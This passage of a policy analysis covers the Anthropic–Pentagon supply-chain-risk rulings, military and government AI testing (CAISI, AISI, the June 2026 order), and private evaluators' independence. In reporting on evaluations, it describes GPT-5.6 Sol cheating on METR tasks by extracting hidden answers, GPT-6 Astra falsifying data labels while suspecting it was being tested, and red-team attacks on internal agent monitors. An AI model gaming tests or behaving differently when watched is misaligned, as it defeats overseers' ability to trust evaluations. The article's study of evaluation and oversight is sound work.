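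Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that depended on it had up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on unrelated business.

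The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth made his determination the next day. Michael called Anthropic a hostile company that could disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government later dropped. Yet on 4 March he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. An unnamed executive had apparently raised the matter with a software supplier, but it was unclear from the papers before Lin whether the concern was about reliability, law or ethics. Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use. If the executive was worried about reliability, the department should have wanted to hear that kind of warning.

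### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier to protect sensitive technology, but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
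| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She reasoned that the law she was applying concerns secret sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that imposing sweeping penalties on Anthropic for publicly criticising the government was retaliation in breach of the First Amendment.

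Lin drew her evidence largely from the government's own words. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record also didn't show that the department had considered less drastic measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government acted.

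The appeals court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, citing an "active military conflict". It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September, Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the law. He relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, the tasks it had refused and the dispute over the overseas operation, which he said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The D.C. Circuit also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic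 refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, among other points. She had been on the panel that refused to suspend Hegseth's decision in April, but she sharply criticised the decision at the May hearing.

The difference in wording explains part of the split between the courts. Under the law in Katsas's case, the government did not have to show that an "adversary" might interfere, so it mattered less that Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. But the wording doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal was both a negotiating position and a public statement, so it is hard to tell which the government punished. Michael's email of 4 March favours Lin's account of the motive, because an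 official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces would probably not have kept working towards a contract with it.

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin recorded Anthropic's reasons but did not need to rule on whether they were correct. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". That ruling is about who decides, and it would apply even if they chose badly.

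Lin accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, and Thayer, who disagreed with her decision, accepted that a company may decline the government's business. The legal dispute was mainly about what else the government can do to a company that declines. This matters for safety claims because a supplier that fears losing its other customers may keep quiet about a weakness in its model.

### Claude's replacement and the appeal

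The Pentagon kept replacing Claude while the courts considered the case. In early March it had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and it narrowly missed that deadline at the start of September. Michael estimated that month that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and Constantin reported that he expected to finish by the end of the month.

Anthropic's reliability objection applied to frontier models in general, so switching suppliers did not resolve it. Government lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, but this is poor evidence that their models were more reliable, because they had a contract to win. OpenAI's agreement also places limits on using its models to direct autonomous weapons, though less firmly than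 Anthropic wanted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

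The petition was still pending then, and Anthropic's legal results were mixed at the start of December. Lin's ruling went against the government-wide ban and the first designation, so civilian agencies could buy Claude again. The second designation still allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors did for it. The National Security Agency is part of the same department and has used Mythos, so the exclusion has not been complete.

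A European developer would have even less law to rely on in a similar dispute. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a company refusing a military use would be protected only by its contract.

### What the military tests for itself

Since the courts left fitness to the government, the quality of the government's testing matters more. The department's rules are fairly demanding on paper. Its 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and that it stops or requests operator input when it can't complete an attack within its limits. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates,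 they must test it again.

Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. During the dispute, Michael was under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve development. He would therefore help judge whether a language model was fit for use in a weapon after arguing publicly that suppliers should not restrict such uses. His public position doesn't disqualify him, but it makes an independent test more important.

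In 1983, Congress created the office that should provide one, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office had been doing redundant work and the cuts would save about $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own trials, but they also want the weapons they are testing, and the office now has about half as many people to check their work.

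The department has published very little about its tests of language models. In January 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on medical tasks, such as summarising a patient's notes. The participants recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The exercise was useful, but the department appears to have published nothing comparable on targeting.

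The tests the department runs on each new Claude model before use could show whether Claude writes a good intelligence summary. They would show much less about how Claude would perform in an autonomous weapon unless the testers also gave it sensor data, deceptive targets and the power to act. Nobody outside the department knows whether the testers did this.

A convincing test would also need many trials. Suppose the department decided that a weapon could wrongly attack someone no more than once in 1,000 decisions. A model with exactly that error rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a mistake (0.999^3,000), so testers would need roughly that many error-free trials to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower. For a limit of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. Payne ran 21 games and Drinkall 90 simulations, which was enough to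 find problems but too few to show that a model was safe.

Testers can run thousands of simulated trials cheaply, but they would then need field trials to check that the simulation resembled combat. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new model. Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use may leave time for the simulations, but probably not for the field trials as well.

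## Weighing tests by governments that are also customers

In the United States and Britain, specialist teams outside the armed forces test frontier models for the state as a whole, at CAISI in the US Commerce Department and at AISI in London. They have advantages that universities and private firms can't match. They can use secret intelligence about what foreign hackers and weapons programmes are attempting, which helps them judge which abilities matter most. Developers give them models before release, often without the safeguards. And their governments can restrict a model by law, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

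Governments that test models also buy them, want their own AI industries to prosper, and may be fighting one of the developers in court. These interests bias testers in different ways. An agency that already depends on a model would rather not learn that the model is unsafe. A department that promotes American technology has a reason to be lenient with American models and harsh with Chinese ones. A government in a dispute with a developer may welcome bad news about that developer's products.

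Findings deserve more weight when they go against what the tester's employer would have preferred. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards is one example, though the public knows of that praise only through Anthropic. CAISI belongs to the department that had just restricted the model, so its researchers had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

Being a customer can also make a government stricter, because an agency that hasn't chosen a supplier wants to find faults before it signs a contract. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, evaluate AI at the procurement stage. The temptation to be lenient comes later, once an agency's staff rely on a model and replacing it would take months.

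### CAISI's access and its missing legal basis

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. When it became CAISI in June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to the US Department of Commerce. It has since been renamed again. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". If the centre published a finding that an American model was dangerous, the foreign regulators it is meant to oppose could cite it.

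According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have to listen to it. Its funding this year is about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A bill in Congress would write its role into law.

CAISI therefore depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and both have updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers "frequently" provide versions with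 weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems and let experts from other agencies take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased.

The announcement doesn't specify who decides what CAISI publishes, or whether a developer can read CAISI's findings before publication, ask for changes or block them. Regardless of these rules, a tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason to be tactful, because a company that dislikes a report may take longer to hand over its next model.

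Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted its page about the three new agreements without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* said the deletion did not necessarily mean the testing had ended. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access, because foreign spies would target the models. That risk is real, especially for versions without safeguards, and an institute with CAISI's budget may struggle to protect the models.

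### What CAISI has been able to publish

CAISI used to publish some detailed evaluations. In the spring it tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised.

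Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish research again. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had already warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. His letter illustrates that a government can keep some tests secret and still publish others.

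The pause was not complete. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited a joint assessment from July in which CAISI and AISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, in mid-June. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI plan.

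Both later assessments were of foreign competitors' models. We would expect this from a body that has to promote American industry, but there is also an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so keeping quiet about their weaknesses protects nobody.

AISI's work offers a rough check on CAISI's. In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models lagged by four to seven months at hacking, less than the eight months CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4. The two institutes measured different abilities at different times, so the difference isn't evidence of bias. Still, an official who had read only CAISI's figure would have thought the American lead somewhat more secure than AISI did.

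CAISI's leaders have also been easy to remove. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to change direction. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in four days after Burns started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. There was also a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, who would have been judging models from Anthropic, his former employer. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director became acting head.

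By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Its researchers are now badly placed to publish anything the White House would dislike, though they may be as capable as ever, and Transformer rates them among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

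### AISI and Britain's interests

AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer found that it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI tests models before release, as it did with Fable 5, and some developers give it versions without safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer also noticed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. The developers could then fix them, but buyers would not learn about them from the cards.

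AISI publishes its own reports, such as those on Mythos Preview, and developers describe its work in their system cards. The reports are better evidence, because in a system card the developer chooses what to include and how to word it. To its credit, Anthropic included AISI's warning that it had not had enough time with Fable 5. A buyer should still ask what rights a developer has to review or delay AISI's own reports.

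The British government also wants to use these companies' products. In February 2025, the department that houses AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using its AI in public services. That July it signed another with OpenAI, which covered public services and investment and promised more sharing of technical information with AISI. Neither memorandum was legally binding. Combining government use and information sharing may have been an efficient way to get AISI better access, but it also means a dispute over a critical report could endanger a commercial partnership.

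Britain's armed forces are potential customers too. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes military AI as a national priority that the new government has pursued even more firmly. AISI is close to other parts of the state that want frontier models. It reportedly gave British intelligence staff access to Mythos Preview, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections give AISI influence that CAISI lacks, but they make it hard to call AISI separate from the customer.

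AISI's published work so far shows little sign of leniency. It found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, and it reported in December that a downloadable Chinese model had matched Mythos 5. Britain also has less reason than the United States to protect American developers' reputations. Any favourable treatment would most likely be in what AISI chose not to test or publish, which outsiders can't see.

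### The June 2026 order, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. According to Just Security, he had pulled a draft in May, hours before a signing ceremony, because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model wouldn't be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The benchmark also won't show whether a model is reliable enough for an agency's work.

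A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model even to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. It also notes that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The secretary acts through NIST's director, so CAISI may have a way to give its views.

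The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if officials took 60 days instead of 30. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the NSA finds a model alarming. It gives no grounds for delaying a release and no way to appeal.

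In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A model that crosses the NSA's threshold is therefore both a possible threat and a product the government wants to distribute.

The NSA has the most mixed interests. It sets the threshold, has used Mythos, and belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic. It also collects foreign intelligence, so it could benefit from having a powerful hacking model a month before anyone else. There is no public evidence that it has misused early access. Few other bodies know enough about advanced hacking to design the benchmark, so it would be hard to give the job to one without a stake in the result.

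### A framework nobody outside could read, and GPT-5.6

On 3 August, the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures the framework would use or its start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

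The government had influenced a major release before the framework was finished. On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it was doing this at the government's request. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. These details come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

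The reasons for the request and for lifting it are not public. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. The approval shows that officials no longer objected to the release, but not whether anyone found the model's safeguards adequate. A developer that advertised such a model as "cleared by the government" would be claiming more than the public evidence supports.

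### Is it a licensing system?

Under a licensing system, a company must apply, wait for an official's approval before selling its product, and face a penalty for selling without it. The June order requires none of this, but Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created such a system in practice. Ten days after Trump denied creating a licensing system, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restricted launch and then waited for approval. Conner thinks a government request is no longer voluntary once the government has punished another company.

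Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to a president deciding these cases under secret rules, without clear authority from Congress. A president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make such abuses hard to detect.

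In October, Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would weaken AISI, which depends heavily on American companies. The framework evidently hasn't stopped all sharing, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards in the autumn, but it could still affect how early AISI gets a model.

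People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. On the day of GPT-5.6's restricted launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as licensing in practice. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models.

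The government has a weak legal basis for making testing compulsory. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked in *Kicking the Tires* for a law that would let the president require it. The most promising was the Defense Production Act, but its powers to collect information mainly concern weaknesses in the industrial base, and Ball and Frazier doubted that it could force a company to hand over a model. They did not consider export controls, which the government used about five weeks later. Just Security expected the courts to stop any permit system without a basis in statute.

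But a court can act only if someone sues, and a developer that sells to the government has good reasons not to. If OpenAI had sued, it would have risked its relationship with a large customer and might have spent longer in court than the 12 days it waited. This can make an informal request harder to challenge than a formal rule.

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for a fast, informal review. Ball and Frazier imagined a developer releasing a powerful hacking model days before an election. A voluntary test two or three weeks earlier would give CISA time to warn election offices and help them prepare. Congress might need years to pass a law, but a downloadable model matched Mythos 5 within months. A short review is also less likely than a long one to make American companies lose their lead.

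The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. The tasks could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and a developer that had seen them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the review procedure, so the government could publish who makes the decision, how long it can take, what justifies a delay and how to appeal. Publishing these rules wouldn't slow the reviews, and it would answer an objection in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* that most employees at the developers can't find out how the system works because they lack security clearances.

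"Licensing in practice" describes what happened to GPT-5.6 better than "voluntary" does. But the evidence is limited because the two best-known cases happened in June, before the framework was final. The government may have treated later releases as genuinely voluntary, but the public can't check while the rules remain secret.

### Testing the testers

Four things determine how much a government's test should count. The first is who chooses the tests, because they can leave out those that a model would fail. The second is who sees the results, because only they can correct a misleading summary. The third is whether the testers can publish, because if they can't, a buyer may hear about only the good results. The fourth is whether anyone who sees the results can act on them, because otherwise a serious finding may change nothing.

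| | CAISI | AISI | Classified review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests? | CAISI, within duties set by the Commerce Department | AISI, which built some of its own cyber ranges | The Treasury, NSA and CISA develop the benchmark; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Who saw the results? | Officials from several agencies; developers receive at least some findings | AISI and the developer; the public sees what either publishes | Officials with clearances; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
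| Who could publish? | CAISI until June 2026; since then, only with the administration's consent | AISI, though a buyer should ask about developers' review rights | Only the government, which would have to declassify the results |
| Who could act? | The developer, or other parts of the government | The developer, or other parts of the British government | Nobody has power under the order to block a release, but the administration has restricted models by other means |

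AISI is the most useful of the three for a buyer that needs evidence it can read, and its lack of power over developers matters less for that purpose. CAISI's tests may be just as good, but an outsider can't rely on results that CAISI isn't free to publish. The classified review may use the best information about real attacks, but the government controls every stage of it and has competing interests.

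A government's decision to restrict a model is also weak evidence about what its testers found. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before it went offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, who were free to ignore CAISI.

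Some buyers and legislators can get test results that aren't public. A federal agency can ask CAISI for its unpublished report on the exact model version the agency plans to buy, including which safeguards were active and which tests the model failed. A member of Congress with the right clearance can ask the NSA for a model's score and the threshold in force at the time, then check whether the developer's system card gives the same impression of the model's hacking ability.

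## Weighing private evaluators and auditors

Most buyers can't ask the NSA for classified test results, so they have to rely on private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Unlike governments, these groups have no army to equip or national industry to promote, but they can examine only what a developer lets them see.

Strictly, an audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, but people call almost any outside check an "audit". In most published work on frontier models, evaluators instead test a model or review the developer's own report about it.

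### Testing a model

A tester with good access can still fail to get a firm result. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

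METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress. It could not check whether future training might teach models to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

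Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, had only three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded in its summary, *Scheming research*, that the low rate was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the 0.17% rate, so a buyer needs the tester's conclusion too.

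Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. Evaluators can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Their willingness to do so makes their other verdicts easier to believe.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

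A reviewer looks for gaps in the developer's written case that a model is safe. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

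Anthropic's next report came out in August. Anthropic gave METR a private version of it, along with a good deal of other unpublished data, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who asked only whether METR agreed that the risk was low would miss the second finding, which matters because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

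Another team had much less information when it reviewed the same report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the evidence behind it was complete. METR published the two reviews on 20 October and 5 November, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

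### Checking whether the company did what it said

An auditor of Anthropic might ask questions that no one can answer by testing the finished model, such as whether the right people approved a Risk Report before a release or whether the filters were on for every customer who was supposed to have them.

Some recent work comes close to an audit. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These tests are good evidence about whether a particular protection works, but they don't establish whether either company follows the rest of its safety policy.

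METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is what the company's research threshold covers. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions and a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can now rely on METR's judgement instead of only Anthropic's, but they still can't check it.

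More formal audits may follow. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A developer could therefore meet the pledge before its auditor has audited anything.

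### How evaluators lose their independence

A developer can influence an outside check by choosing the evaluator, paying for the work, restricting access or time, or approving what the evaluator publishes. We know a lot about these terms because the evaluators disclose them. The most candid account of them is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two later agreements that place evaluators inside OpenAI.

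| Outside check | Time and access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final version, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR on four developers | A one-month window; each developer's most capable internal models | Each could redact its own information or drop out silently, but none could veto the joint report |
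| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

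Because developers could drop out silently, any of the four could have left to stop METR from publishing something embarrassing, and readers would have seen a report on three companies with no sign of the fourth. METR also wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but it would be more worrying if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

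Even a small edit to an evaluator's report can remove useful information. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's thresholds. OpenAI later asked METR to delete a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the deletion and did not change its conclusions, but the comparison would have helped readers judge how OpenAI responded to METR's advice.

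Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. It accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), argues that METR still isn't independent, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has at the company. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of those staff.

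Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others distrust evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Beliefs shared with that movement might make an evaluator too ready to see danger, whereas the friendship and dependence that Gyges alleges might make it too lenient. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count somewhat against Gyges's charge, but they don't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

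Evaluators who work inside a company see more evidence, but they also make more friends there. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic has given a METR team access comparable to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that evaluators can see material it can't safely publish and then report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

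An evaluator can have financial interests other than shares. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. A finding that put customers off AI could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract is worth.

The terms can also turn out narrower than the evaluator expected. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the November agreements fell short of this. Transluce said the same of its own agreement. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Outsiders can't tell who is right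 without seeing the agreed scope. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its assessment publicly, and without that right a buyer might have mistaken its eventual report for a full assessment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how these incentives affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors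 more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants' readings vary), and the worst polluters cut it most. The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements.

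The result is a good reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. A central fund could collect a fee from every developer and appoint the evaluators. Rechecks may be even easier to copy, since AISI or another evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the first team's tests without waiting for a new law.

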